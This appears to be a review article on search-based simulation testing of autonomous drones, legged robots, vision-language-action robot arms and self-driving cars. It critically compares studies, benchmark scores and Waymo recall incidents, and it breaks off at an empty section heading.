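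Test generation goes as follows:

1. Choose the leg of the mission with the most room for boxes around it.
2. Generate random pairs of boxes for 100 rounds and keep those with the smallest predicted distances.
3. For another 100 rounds, swap in new pairs that make the collection more varied, provided their predicted distance is below 1.5 metres.
4. Run the final collection in the full simulator and keep the tests that really bring the drone too close.

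In 375 of 900 simulations (42%) on three competition missions, the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box. With the random generator that produced the training data, it did so in 265 of 2,716, or about 10%. That generator followed rules about sensible box positions, so unrestricted random placement would probably have done worse.

However, the two rates come from different missions. Shrinah and colleagues measured the 10% only on the training mission, and random boxes may cause failures more or less often on other missions. If the 10% did hold there, the extra failures found with the network would make up for the simulations used to train it after about 830 guided simulations, not counting the failures found while collecting the training data. The study ran 900, slightly more than that.

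The predictions were also less accurate on other missions. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) and the hit rate.

| Mission | Times the route crosses the obstacle area | Typical error | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mission, random tests | 1 | 0.50 m | 10% |
| Mission 4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 49% |
| Mission 2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 34% |
| Mission 5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 42% |

Shrinah and colleagues explain that on missions 2 and 5 the drone comes back through the obstacle area, where it may pass a box again. The network accounts for only one leg. This explanation fits the pattern, but the pattern rests on only three missions. Part of the increase in error over the training mission may also come from choosing the tests with the smallest predicted distances. This favours tests whose distances the network underestimates, which would raise the error even on a familiar mission.

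An error of 1.46 metres is almost as large as the safety limit, yet the hit rate on mission 5 was still 42%. A surrogate used only to choose promising tests can be useful despite large errors, as long as the full simulator checks them. Another 73 of the 900 flights ran out of time. The study didn't count these as hits, although a drone that can't find its way past two boxes may also have a fault.

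### Varied boxes, similar flights

After the competitions, Shrinah and colleagues ran their own comparison of their method with the entries, using the published test data and each year's scoring rules. On the three missions, the method came first under the 2024 rules (57.80 points against 23.30 for WOGAN-UAV) and under the 2025 rules (a final value of 4.75 against 8.50 for Pseudo-Random). Under the 2026 rules it came second with 6.50, behind Intelligent-UAV-Gen with 5.50.

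Its failures were unusually repeatable. Of the 60 tests scored under the 2025 rules, 58 again brought the drone within 1.5 metres on average over three runs. For PALM, the next best, the figure was 40 of 60.

The comparison favours the new method in some ways, because Shrinah and colleagues knew the missions and scoring formulas in advance and the simulation budget excluded the 2,716 training tests. The 2026 result is also not an official placing. The organisers' dataset, *UAV Testing Competition 2026* (2026), covers four missions instead of three, and according to ICST's call for entries, each of the two venues ranks its entrants separately.

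The 2026 rules revealed a weakness. The new method had the most varied boxes on all three missions, but its flights were the least varied of the four tools on two missions and the second least varied on the other. The formula for the variety of boxes helps explain this:

variety of boxes = (area covered by all boxes together / average area of one box) × (1 + relative spread of the areas)

If 20 tests contain 40 boxes of equal size that would not overlap on a shared map, the result is 40. The method scored 39 on mission 2. Small boxes can easily avoid overlap, but 40 boxes of 100 square metres each would need 4,000 square metres. The permitted area has only 2,800, so some must overlap and the first factor can't exceed 28. The formula therefore favours small boxes, which may push the drone only slightly off its route.

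The organisers measure the variety of flights by averaging each flight path's distance from the path most similar to it. Duplicates lower this score, unlike the variety score in the 2021 road competition. TLQD, another 2026 entrant, scored 9 to 16 times as high as the new method on this measure but had lower failure scores on all three missions.

Shrinah and colleagues suspect that the small boxes and the narrow zone around a single leg made the flights similar, rather than the surrogate, but they haven't tested this. Their third step maximises the variety of the boxes, so an engineer who wants different failures would need a search that also measures how the drone flies.

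### What one benchmark can establish

A shared benchmark lets researchers test one component in several tools. *SaFliTe* (Zhu et al., 2026) uses a language model to judge which tests are worth running. On the 2024 benchmark, adding it increased the number of tests that caused safety violations by 234.5% for DeepHyperion-UAV, 33.3% for CAMBA and 17.8% for TUMB. Of the three, DeepHyperion-UAV had submitted the fewest tests in the competition and TUMB the most, which suggests that such a filter mainly helps searches that waste many simulations.

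The benchmark is a much weaker guide to which tool an engineer should use on another drone. All the scores come from one autopilot and its avoidance module, and three of the missions have stayed the same since 2024. The longer those missions stay in use, the more developers can tailor their tools to them, deliberately or not. The results can also depend heavily on a single mission. Evolv-1 had the best failure score on two of the three and the second-worst on the other.

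The results also don't show how safe PX4 is. The tests contain no moving obstacles, which caused most of the trouble in StellaUAV's experiments. After the first competition, Khatiri and colleagues planned to add trees, buildings, wind and changes in lighting, but under ICST's 2026 call, entrants still vary only the size and placement of objects. The competition scores also come entirely from simulated flights. Khatiri and colleagues point out that tests with only two boxes are easier to set up in the real world, so they would be a practical first check of whether a physical drone gets into the same trouble.

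## Ground robots and robot arms

Surrealist, the tool that moves boxes around to endanger a drone, has also been used to test ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial plants. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) describe how they adapted the tool to this robot and how engineers at ANYbotics, the Swiss company that makes ANYmal, then used the tool for six months. Two of the five authors work at ANYbotics.

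### From five layouts to 429 tests

In the pilot study, the simulated robot had to walk to a goal 10 metres away, past stationary obstacles. The search started from five hand-made seed scenarios: two boxes side by side, two boxes offset from each other, two cylinders, a straight corridor and an L-shaped corridor. In the three symmetric layouts, the gap was 2 metres wide.

Surrealist moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to reduce the minimum distance between the robot and the obstacles. At the engineers' request, it could also move the robot's starting position, because a standard doorway has a fixed width but the robot may detect it differently from another angle. The researchers also changed the distance calculation, which had treated the drone as a point, to treat ANYmal as a box, because one of the robot's corners can touch a wall while its centre is well clear.

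Each run has one of three outcomes. In a success, the robot reaches the goal in time without a collision. In a safety stop, a separate safety function halts the robot because it is about to hit something. In a timeout, the robot doesn't reach the goal in time.

The last two outcomes can point to opposite faults. Exp-Nav-A, the first algorithm tested, handled wide gaps well but often failed when they were narrower than 1.5 metres. Sometimes the robot kept walking until the safety function stopped it. At other times it did not enter a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time looking for another route. The fitness function guides the search only towards the first fault, because a robot that stays out of a gap also keeps its distance from the obstacles.

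The table shows the results for this algorithm (A) and a newer one (B). The timeout column is the total minus successes and safety stops.

| Algorithm | Tests evolved against | Tests | Success | Safety stop | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 429 | 40.3% | 42.2% | 17.5% |
| B | A | 429 | 71.2% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| B | B | 422 | 68.3% | 11.1% | 20.6% |

B's advantage comes entirely from having fewer safety stops. It timed out slightly more often than A on the same tests.

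### Why the comparison is not neutral

The first two rows compare the algorithms on tests that a search selected because they were hard for A. Suppose two algorithms each fail in 10% of all layouts, but in different ones. A search that targets the first algorithm collects layouts from the 10% where that algorithm fails, so the first fails nearly all of them and the second passes most. The second looks far better, although the two are equally good. Targeting the second algorithm instead would have reversed the ranking.

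The second test suite, evolved against B, helps to check for this effect. B succeeded in 68.3% of those tests, while A succeeded in 40.3% of the tests evolved against A. This 28-percentage-point lead suggests that B is better. However, A never ran on B's suite. A success rate there well above 40.3% would have shown how much of A's poor result came from the choice of tests.

The second suite is weak evidence for Khatiri and colleagues' further claim that the search adapts to each algorithm's weaknesses. B's success rate was only 2.9 points lower on its own suite than on A's, and with about 420 tests in each, chance alone could easily produce a difference of six points. The results also varied by layout. From A's suite to its own, B's success rate fell from 98.3% to 76.3% with the cylinders but rose from 69.2% to 89.8% with the offset boxes, so the offset-box tests aimed at A were harder for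 B than those aimed at B.

The study had no random baseline either. It reports that the generated tests reduced A's success rate to 40.3%, but the size of that reduction is unknown without A's success rate on random layouts.

### Six months at the company

After the pilot, a senior engineer who had not taken part in it led a team that applied the tool to five proprietary algorithms. The team generated tests against the current release, using three of the five seeds, and then ran the same tests on four candidates for the next release. This favours the candidates, because one that merely fails in different places from the current release will look like an improvement.

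The company keeps the results of these tests confidential, so the evidence from this phase is a survey of eight engineers. All eight rated the tool effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, and four found its tests harder than those they usually wrote by hand. Only three had used the tool themselves, while the other five knew it from presentations and discussions. Three reported a significant gain in efficiency. Four considered it about as fast as existing methods and saw automation as the main benefit.

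Surrealist had already produced every failure that one engineer had seen. But field tests of the current release revealed two new types of failure, and the team then asked Khatiri to generate simulated tests that targeted them. The engineers' main doubts about the simulation were that it lacked sensor noise, its obstacles were too regular, and it had no people or other moving objects.

Integration took three months and about 80% of Khatiri's time, though the two tools needed only about 600 lines of new code. Much of the work was learning how the company's software fitted together, according to his doctoral thesis, *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026). The integration followed several months of discussions about the topic, confidentiality and intellectual property.

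The thesis also describes a later extension that moved the tests to Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many robots at once on a graphics processor. A suite of 400 tests had taken more than four hours in the original simulator, which delayed feedback to the engineers who train navigation models. The same suite took less than ten minutes in Isaac Gym on a laptop. Promising models still go through the slower simulator afterwards, with the robot's full software.

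The extra speed allows several robots to attempt each test, so engineers get two scores. The first is the average collision rate over all tests, and the second is the share of tests in which at least one robot collided. Suppose 20 robots attempt each of 400 tests, and one robot collides in each of 100 tests. The average collision rate is 1.25%, but 25% of the tests had a collision. The second score rises with the number of robots, so it is a fair way to compare models only if they get the same number of attempts per test.

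Faster simulation would also make a fairer comparison practical. With five algorithms, engineers could evolve a test suite against each one and run every algorithm on every suite. Those 25 suite runs would take over 100 hours at the old speed but about four hours at the new speed, not counting the searches that create the suites.

### Generated fields and stressful routes

Earlier researchers had to establish whether they could find a ground robot's faults in simulation. A team at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS collected 33 navigation bugs from the code history of Mana, an experimental robot for rough terrain. Only one, which involved mechanical vibration, needed a highly realistic simulation to reproduce.

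The team then tested Oz, a commercial weeding robot, in randomly generated crop fields. *The virtual lands of Oz* (2020) compares the results with the manufacturer's field tests. Although the simulated physics was crude, the virtual tests revealed most of the software faults found in the field, including the one that caused most of the failures. They also revealed a fault that the field tests had missed and that the manufacturer confirmed, according to LAAS-CNRS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems*. But the simulation produced failures that would not occur in a real field.

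The robot Oz can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so a tester has to decide whether to repeat a run in the same field or try a new field. *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* studies this trade-off. Other researchers use search to guide the generation of test worlds, as in AmbieGen.

A tester can also leave the surroundings alone and search for a difficult route. If the search picks waypoints freely, many routes will be physically impossible, and a robot that fails to follow one has no fault. Hildebrandt, Elbaum and colleagues (2020) avoid this with a model of the robot's physics:

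1. From the robot's current state, calculate which positions it could reach in the next time step. For a drone with four motors, trying five speeds for each gives 625 possible states.
2. Extend the route to each waypoint within reach.
3. Score the extended routes by how much stress they are likely to cause, keep the best ones and repeat.

Stress here means the largest distance between where the robot should be and where it is. One scoring rule, written by hand, used the robot's speed and the turn angle at each waypoint, because a fast robot tends to overshoot a sharp corner. Another was trained on earlier random routes. On average, the hand-written rule produced 56% more stress than random scoring, and the learned rule 41% more. A commercial drone strayed up to 6 metres from its route. The method should also suit wheeled robots if the tester supplies a different physical model, but Hildebrandt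 and colleagues tested it only on drones.

### Arms that follow instructions

*Stress Testing of Single-Arm Robots Through Constraint-Based Generation of Continuous Trajectories* describes RobTest, a tool for testing industrial robot arms. It generates collision-free paths that put a heavy load on the robot's computer.

A newer kind of arm runs on a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the apple" and outputs movements. This gives testers much more to vary, including which objects are on the table, their positions and orientations, the lighting, the camera angle and the wording of the instruction. VLATest, a widely used test generator, varies all of these at random.

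Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, replace random generation with a search that learns where a model fails. They vary only the object, its position and its orientation. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Generate a set of random scenes.
2. Until there has been at least one success and one failure, run the scene that differs most from those already tested.
3. After that, train a classifier on all the results so far. Go through the new scenes in order, starting with the most unusual, and run the first one that the classifier predicts will fail. If it predicts no failures, run the most unusual scene.
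4. Add the result to the training data and return to step 1.

Another version gives each scene a score:

score = α × predicted chance of failure + (1 − α) × difference from earlier scenes

The weight α grows from 0 to 0.85 during the search, so the search explores first and later concentrates on likely failures. For example, one scene might have a 90% predicted chance of failure and a difference of 0.2, and another 30% and 0.8. At test 50 of 200, α is 0.25 and the second scene scores higher, 0.68 to 0.38. At test 150, α is 0.75 and the first scores higher, 0.73 to 0.43.

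The classifier learns only from whether each test passed or failed, but these models fail often enough that a few tests provide examples of both. The simulator checks whether the arm has grasped and lifted the object, so the study doesn't need a judge like the vision-language models Saurabh and colleagues evaluated.

Kanwal and colleagues tested four models on picking up one of seven objects, such as a can, a carrot or a sponge. They chose this task because the models had done best on it in earlier studies. Each method ran 200 tests and was repeated ten times. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 failed 35.6% of the random tests and 65.3% of the tests from the best of the four guided versions. In 200 tests, that is about 71 failures compared with 131, and random testing would need about 367 tests to find 131. Choosing unusual scenes without a classifier raised the failure rate only to 36.5%.

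It is less clear how varied the additional failures are. The share of positions on the table that objects visited during failed runs rose only from 78% to 83%, and the share of the seven objects that caused at least one failure was already 96% with random tests. Both measures were near their maximum from the start. Neither would reveal whether the classifier had learned that one object is hard to grasp and kept choosing it.

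### What a high hit rate means

*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher hit rate. Each of three models took 100 tests on each of four tasks: picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it on another and putting it into another. The models failed 1,108 of the 1,200 tests (92.3%).

VLAMotor selects tests before running any of them. VLATest supplies random candidates, and VLAMotor uses the model's internal representation of the image and instruction to compare each candidate with the model's training data. It then checks whether the most similar training examples support the action the model chose. If they give a weight of 0.3 to that action and 0.6 to another, the uncertainty score is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. VLAMotor keeps the candidates with the highest scores and removes near-duplicates. Unlike FATE-VLA, it needs access to the model's internals and training data.

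But a test generator can have a high hit rate just because the model is bad. If an arm's gripper were broken, every test would fail, so even the worst generator would score 100%. Liao and colleagues use VLATest's random tests as a baseline for two of their three models, RT-1-X and OpenVLA. On these models, 669 of VLATest's 800 tests failed, compared with 723 of VLAMotor's 800. VLATest does not support the third model, π<sub>0.5</sub>, so there is no baseline for the 385 failures in VLAMotor's 400 tests of that model.

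The last column of this table shows how many random tests would find as many failures as 100 guided ones.

| Study | Model | Random tests that failed | Guided tests that failed | Random tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanwal and colleagues | GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 65.3% | 183 |
| Kanwal and colleagues | EO-1 | 36.7% | 60.0% | 163 |
| Kanwal and colleagues | π<sub>0</sub> | 54.0% | 73.7% | 136 |
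| Liao and colleagues | RT-1-X and OpenVLA | 83.6% | 90.4% | 108 |
| Kanwal and colleagues | OpenVLA | 95.3% | 97.5% | 102 |

The searches that saved the least work therefore had the two highest hit rates. Kanwal and colleagues conclude that complex testing methods are not justified for OpenVLA. Hit rates from different studies are also hard to compare. For example, in the pick-up task, OpenVLA failed 95.3% of Kanwal and colleagues' random tests but only 91 of the 100 tests that VLAMotor selected.

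Developers also learn little about what makes a scene difficult when nearly every test fails. In the task of putting one object on another, 299 of VLAMotor's 300 tests failed, which leaves only one success to compare them with. Developers would learn more by simplifying the scenes until the model begins to succeed.

The stronger result for VLAMotor is the variety of its tests. They covered 83% of the possible object positions, compared with 64% for VLATest.

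### Turning failures into training data

Liao and colleagues also used the failures to improve the models. A language model that can read images describes what went wrong in a run and builds a correction from 16 predefined skills, such as locating the object again, changing the gripper's width or retrying the grasp. If the corrected movement succeeds in the simulator, it becomes a training example. The researchers then retrain the tested model on these examples and its original data.

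The retrained models succeeded in 683 of 1,200 new tests, compared with 92 successes for the original models on the earlier tests. Because the tests differed, easier scenes could explain part of the gain, but they can't explain most of it. RT-1-X and OpenVLA had succeeded in only 16% of VLATest's random tests before retraining, and they succeeded in 56% of the new tests afterwards.

It is less certain that the search for failures caused the improvement. The models were retrained on successful movements from the same simulator and the same four tasks, which might have helped even if the scenes had been chosen at random. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to retrain another copy on the same number of successful movements from random scenes.

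π<sub>0.5</sub> also controlled a physical arm in 80 new tests that reproduced simulated scenes. The original model failed all 80, and the retrained one succeeded in 46. This is good evidence that training in simulation helped the real arm. It is weaker evidence that the simulator can predict which tests a real arm will fail, because the original model failed every test, so a simulator that always predicted failure would have been right every time. The retrained model allows a better check, since it succeeded in 59% of its simulated tests and 57.5% of the physical ones. But similar averages can hide different results in individual scenes, and to trust a simulated failure, a developer needs to know whether the same scene also fails on the real arm.

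## Navigation situations that tests seldom cover

Most published searches move obstacles or other vehicles and look for collisions, but self-driving cars also fail in other ways in traffic. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its cars because they drove past stopped school buses and into flood water, roadworks and closed freeway lanes, and because they didn't stay stopped when police officers signalled them to. Waymo knew of no collisions from the school-bus or closed-lane incidents. Manufacturers report US recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, so the public can read Waymo's own account of several of these failures.

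Searches that vary the movements of a car and a pedestrian do cover some kinds of real accident. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the road near a school. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is looking into the crash.

The table compares twelve searches that tested a moving vehicle or robot.

| Search | What it varied | What it looked for |
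|---|---|---|
| Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, pedestrian warning | Movements of the car and a pedestrian | Near-collisions |
| Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, emergency brake | The same, plus the weather and the shape of the road | Collisions |
| FITEST | Two cars, a pedestrian, a traffic sign and fog | Broken safety requirements |
| AV-Fuzzer | Lane changes and speeds of other vehicles | Collisions |
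| DeepHyperion | Shape of the road | Lane departures |
| MORLOT | Another car, a pedestrian and the weather, all during the run | Violations of six requirements |
| *Dynasto* | Another car's manoeuvres | Collisions |
| EVITA | Starts and destinations of several automated cars, traffic lights | Many varied interactions |
| StellaUAV | Positions and speeds of obstacles, in several kinds of weather | Flights too close to an obstacle |
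| Surrealist, drone | Boxes | Flights too close to an obstacle |
| Surrealist, ANYmal | Obstacles and the robot's starting position | Small distances to an obstacle |
| Hildebrandt and colleagues | A drone's waypoints | Large deviations from the route |

Seven of the twelve papers looked only for collisions or small distances. Four varied the weather, three had other road users that responded to the system under test, and one varied a route with several legs. None varied map errors, errors in the robot's estimate of its own position, sensor faults, loose ground, standing water, lane closures or hand signals. The twelve aren't a random sample, so these counts can't represent the whole field, but the papers span ten years and include cars, drones and a walking robot.

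### People and vehicles that react

Developers of new navigation methods also test them with people who ignore the robot. *LiDAR-based Humanoid Navigation in Dynamic, Non-Convex Environments via Spatio-Temporal Safe Corridors* (Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2026) had a simulated humanoid robot walk to a goal inside a moving U-shaped object. Each arena contained people, stationary obstacles and moving obstacles, with three to seven of each. The people wandered at random at 0.8 metres per second. The moving obstacles kept a constant speed and direction, as the robot's planner assumes when it predicts their paths.

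The robot reached its goal in 48 of 50 trials (96%) in the largest arena, which measured 24 by 24 metres. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.5% to 14%. This arena had only one person for every 115 square metres on average. The success rate fell in an arena of 8 by 8 metres, where the same number of people and obstacles occupied a ninth of the space. The layouts were random, so the results don't show how the robot would cope with the hardest ones.

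People who wander at random can make a test too hard, because they may walk into a robot that is standing still. They can also make it too easy. When two people meet in a corridor, both may step to the same side, then both to the other. A person who ignores the robot will never get into this situation with it.

A tester who simulates people reacting to a robot has to decide at what distance they notice it, whether they give way and to which side. Each decision adds parameters, and a search will select unrealistic values if they cause more collisions. EVITA avoids the problem by running the same driving software in every car, but there is no such software for pedestrians. In MORLOT and *Dynasto*, the other road users learn to cause collisions, so they react as opponents rather than as ordinary people would.

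A score based on distance can also be misleading, because a robot may be two metres from a person and already unable to stop. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains neural networks to estimate whether a robot can still avoid a collision, given its speed, its direction and the movement of the obstacles. In simulation and on physical robots, planners that used this estimate avoided collisions better than those that used distances alone. A search could use the same estimate as its fitness function, though the estimate depends on assumptions about how the obstacles will move.

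### Wrong maps and wrong positions

A simulator stores the exact position of everything, so testers have to add position errors. A constant error can be encoded as one number. Real errors can also grow slowly or jump, and encoding these takes more numbers and some knowledge of how the real sensors behave.

A car 1.8 metres wide has 85 centimetres on each side when it is centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide. If its position estimate is wrong by 90 centimetres sideways, the car crosses the lane marking while its software places it in the centre. The score must therefore use the car's true position from the simulator, not the software's estimate.

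If a search can vary the size of the error, it will end up at the largest one allowed. Engineers learn more from the smallest error that causes a failure. NSGA-II can search for that error with two objectives, minimizing its size and maximizing the departure from the lane.

Maps also become outdated. A tester can reproduce this by changing the simulated world, for example by closing a lane or blocking a door, without updating the software's map. The search would then vary the position and size of the change.

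### Missions with several legs

Long missions use up the simulation budget. A three-hour campaign has time for only 12 missions of 15 minutes. The cause of a failure is also harder to find, because a vehicle that turns too wide at one waypoint may not fail until two waypoints later.

In *Search-Based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025), Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues searched for difficult routes for three simulated vessels (a tanker and two underwater vehicles) to find situations in which a vessel's navigation software should adapt its behaviour. Their tool, WPgen, starts from an existing route of six or seven waypoints and moves all but the first. It discards routes whose waypoints are too close together.

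WPgen uses NSGA-II with two scores, neither of which involves collisions. One is the distance between the new waypoints and the original ones, which should be small. The other measures how unstable the vessel's path is and should be large:

instability = sum over all legs of (recorded positions on the leg / distance between the leg's original waypoints)

Suppose two original waypoints are 500 metres apart and the simulator records one position per second. A vessel that takes 250 seconds scores 0.5 for this leg, and one that weaves and takes 400 seconds scores 0.8.

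The formula has two weaknesses. It divides by the original distance, so moving two waypoints further apart raises the score even if the vessel sails straight. If the vessel misses a waypoint, the sum has fewer legs, so the clearest navigation failures can lower the score.

Nylænder and colleagues compared three versions of WPgen with random search, giving each method 10,000 simulations per run and 30 runs per vessel. All three did better than random search on the tanker. On one underwater vehicle, two versions did better and the third did worse. On the other, there was no significant difference. The version that did worse started from slight variations of the original route, so starting from a known route doesn't always help.

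The researchers also sorted the legs of the best routes by how the vessel moved. They counted a leg as unstable if the vessel repeatedly swung about at least one of its axes, for example by rolling from side to side. On the tanker's routes, 81% to 83% of the legs were unstable, and the tanker never missed a waypoint. On the underwater vehicles' routes, 18% to 25% of the legs were unstable, and the vehicle missed the waypoint on another 2% to 7%. The researchers give no such figures for the original routes, so it is unclear how much of the tanker's instability came from the search.

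Nylænder and colleagues note that most scenario-based tests of autonomous vessels focus on avoiding collisions. Testers can also use search to look for poor navigation in an empty environment, as their search and the drone routes of Hildebrandt and colleagues show.

### Ground, contact and falls

Most failures in the humanoid tests were falls rather than collisions. As the arena became more crowded, the robot needed more extreme steps to avoid obstacles and sometimes lost its balance. The ANYmal study by Khatiri and colleagues had no separate category for falls.

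Kumbhar and Artemiadis counted a fall if the robot's torso dropped below half a metre or tilted by more than 45 degrees. A search could score each run by how close the robot came to these limits. If the torso's largest tilt during a run is 30 degrees, the margin is 15 degrees. However, a robot may stay nearly upright until its last step, so this score may not guide the search much.

A better score might be the share of the robot's *capture region* that is free of obstacles. This region is made up of the places where the robot could put down its foot and still come to a stop within a few steps. If obstacles cover most of it, the robot is in danger even while it stands upright. In tests with random pushes, most failures occurred because a push left the robot nowhere safe to step.

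Describing the ground takes more detail than describing boxes. A tester has to specify its height, grip and firmness at every point, and the simulator has to calculate the forces on each of the robot's feet. Even AmbieGen, whose encoding could include slopes and surfaces, tested only flat roads.

### Weather and degraded sensors

Testers can easily add fog or rain to a simulated image, but reproducing how bad weather affects lidar, tyres and the road is harder.

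Waymo's flood recall shows that detecting a hazard isn't always enough. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, it changed its maps and stopped the cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding.

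A score based on the distance to vehicles and pedestrians would not have led a search to this failure. A better score would be the car's speed when it reaches the water, or zero if it stops in time. The simulator would need either realistic sensor readings of water or a way to signal water ahead directly to the planner. It wouldn't need to model how a car floats, because the wrong decision comes before the car enters the water.

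Kumbhar and Artemiadis tested imperfect sensing by adding noise to the robot's measurements and a 15-millisecond delay to its controls. Failures in 50 trials rose from 2 to 13. They added both at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. A search could vary each separately and look for the smallest disturbance that makes the robot fail, much as Schultz and colleagues did with faults in 1993.

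### Signs, gestures and temporary closures

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on the side of the bus, is extended. According to Waymo's account of its first recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars stopped or slowed for the bus, but drove on while the stop arm was still out if the software detected that they might be in the bus's way. This was due to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles.

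This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem, which appeared only after an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and finished updating all 3,067 cars on 17 November.

In November 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reported that NHTSA was examining whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

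A human mistake contributed to at least one of the later incidents, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. To find such a failure, a search would have to include the assistant's answer in the scenario and try wrong and late answers.

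Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 because they could enter freeway roadworks at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on a single day. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the roadworks, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. By 29 June, all the driverless cars had new software.

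Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. It then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, although it had no software fix for the closed-lane problem. A second recall that day addressed cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand.

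A lane closure is hard to encode because it is signaled by the arrangement of many objects. If a search moves 20 cones independently, most of the layouts won't look like a lane closure. An encoding could instead specify the closed lane, where the closure begins, its length and the spacing of the cones, and a program could then place the cones. The software that Parashar and Fan tested often hit the cones, but Waymo's cars in the Bay Area drove between them, so those cars would have passed a test that checks only for contact.

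Gestures are even harder to test, because the tester has to describe a moving body and the camera images must be realistic enough for the software to recognise the signal. Judging the car by the usual traffic rules can also give the wrong verdict, because an officer may hold a car at a green light. *LawBreaker*'s language could not express the rule about obeying ferry staff, which also depends on human instructions.

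Tests of indoor robots also seldom cover signs and spoken directions. Chandaka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans*, built a robot that reads signs and asks people the way. They knew of no suitable simulator for these skills, so they created a simulated hospital with room labels, signs and people who give scripted answers. In two real buildings, the robot found the right room in 7 of 12 trials, compared with 1 of 12 without signs and directions. The difference was smaller in the simulated hospital, where it found the right room in 8 of 14 trials, compared with 6 of 14 without them.

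The simulated robot also failed for different reasons. Chandaka and colleagues identified up to three causes for each failure and calculated how often each kind occurred.

| Cause | Real buildings | Simulated hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting something that wasn't there, or mistaking it for something else | 33% | 21% |
| Missing an object | 27% | 21% |
| Faulty reasoning | 20% | 7% |
| Wrong directions from a person | 13% | 0% |
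| Error in the map or in the robot's position | 7% | 14% |
| Planning or controlling the movement | 0% | 29% |

In the real buildings, the robot often mistook posters for signs or room labels. The scripted people in the simulator never caused a failure by giving wrong directions. However, narrow simulated corridors caused planning problems that did not occur in the real buildings. There were few trials, but a search in this simulator might mainly find planning faults and miss the faults that matter most in practice.

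### Which scores would have led to Waymo's failures

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first federal investigation, describes the problem as traffic violations rather than crashes. A search guided by distance to other objects could easily have missed these violations, because if no child is in the road, a car that passes a bus while the bus's stop arm is out may keep as far from everything as a car that passes legally a minute later.

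When cones close a lane, a distance score could lead the search away from runs in which the car wrongly enters that lane. Suppose a broken-down vehicle partly blocks the open lane. A car that squeezes past it leaves a gap of 50 centimetres, while a car that swerves between the cones into the empty closed lane leaves 3 metres. The second run gets a safer score, so the search discards it.

The table suggests a more useful score for each failure.

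| Failure | Possible score | When the car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Driving past a school bus | Time the car moves off minus time the stop arm folds in | Below zero |
| Entering a closed lane | Distance from the car to the edge of the closed area | Zero |
| Overtaking a rolling roadblock | Distance from the car to the police vehicle ahead | Below zero, once the car has passed |
| Ignoring a hand signal | Time the car moves off minus time the officer waves it on | Below zero |

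If the stop arm folds in after 20 seconds and the car moves off after 23, the school-bus score is 3. If the car moves off after 12 seconds, the score is −8. But a car may always wait three seconds after the arm folds in and so score 3 in every test until the fault appears. The search would then need a second guide, such as how close the software came to deciding that it was blocking the bus, which usually only the developer can measure. VioHawk's forbidden areas are already suitable for testing closed lanes, as long as the tester adds the closure to the map of forbidden areas but not to the car's own map.

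Such scores are easy to design once the failures are known, but two published methods need less hindsight. FITEST gives higher scores to tests in which one function of the car unsafely overrides another. Waymo's accounts of the school buses and the roadworks both describe this kind of conflict, in which the cars gave too much weight to not blocking the bus or to avoiding another hazard. CoCoMagic gives higher scores to tests in which two versions of the software behave differently. The school-bus problem began with one release, so a comparison with the previous release could have revealed it before the cars went into service. For either method to work, the search space would have had to include a school bus with a working stop arm.

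### Freezing, getting stuck and blocking others

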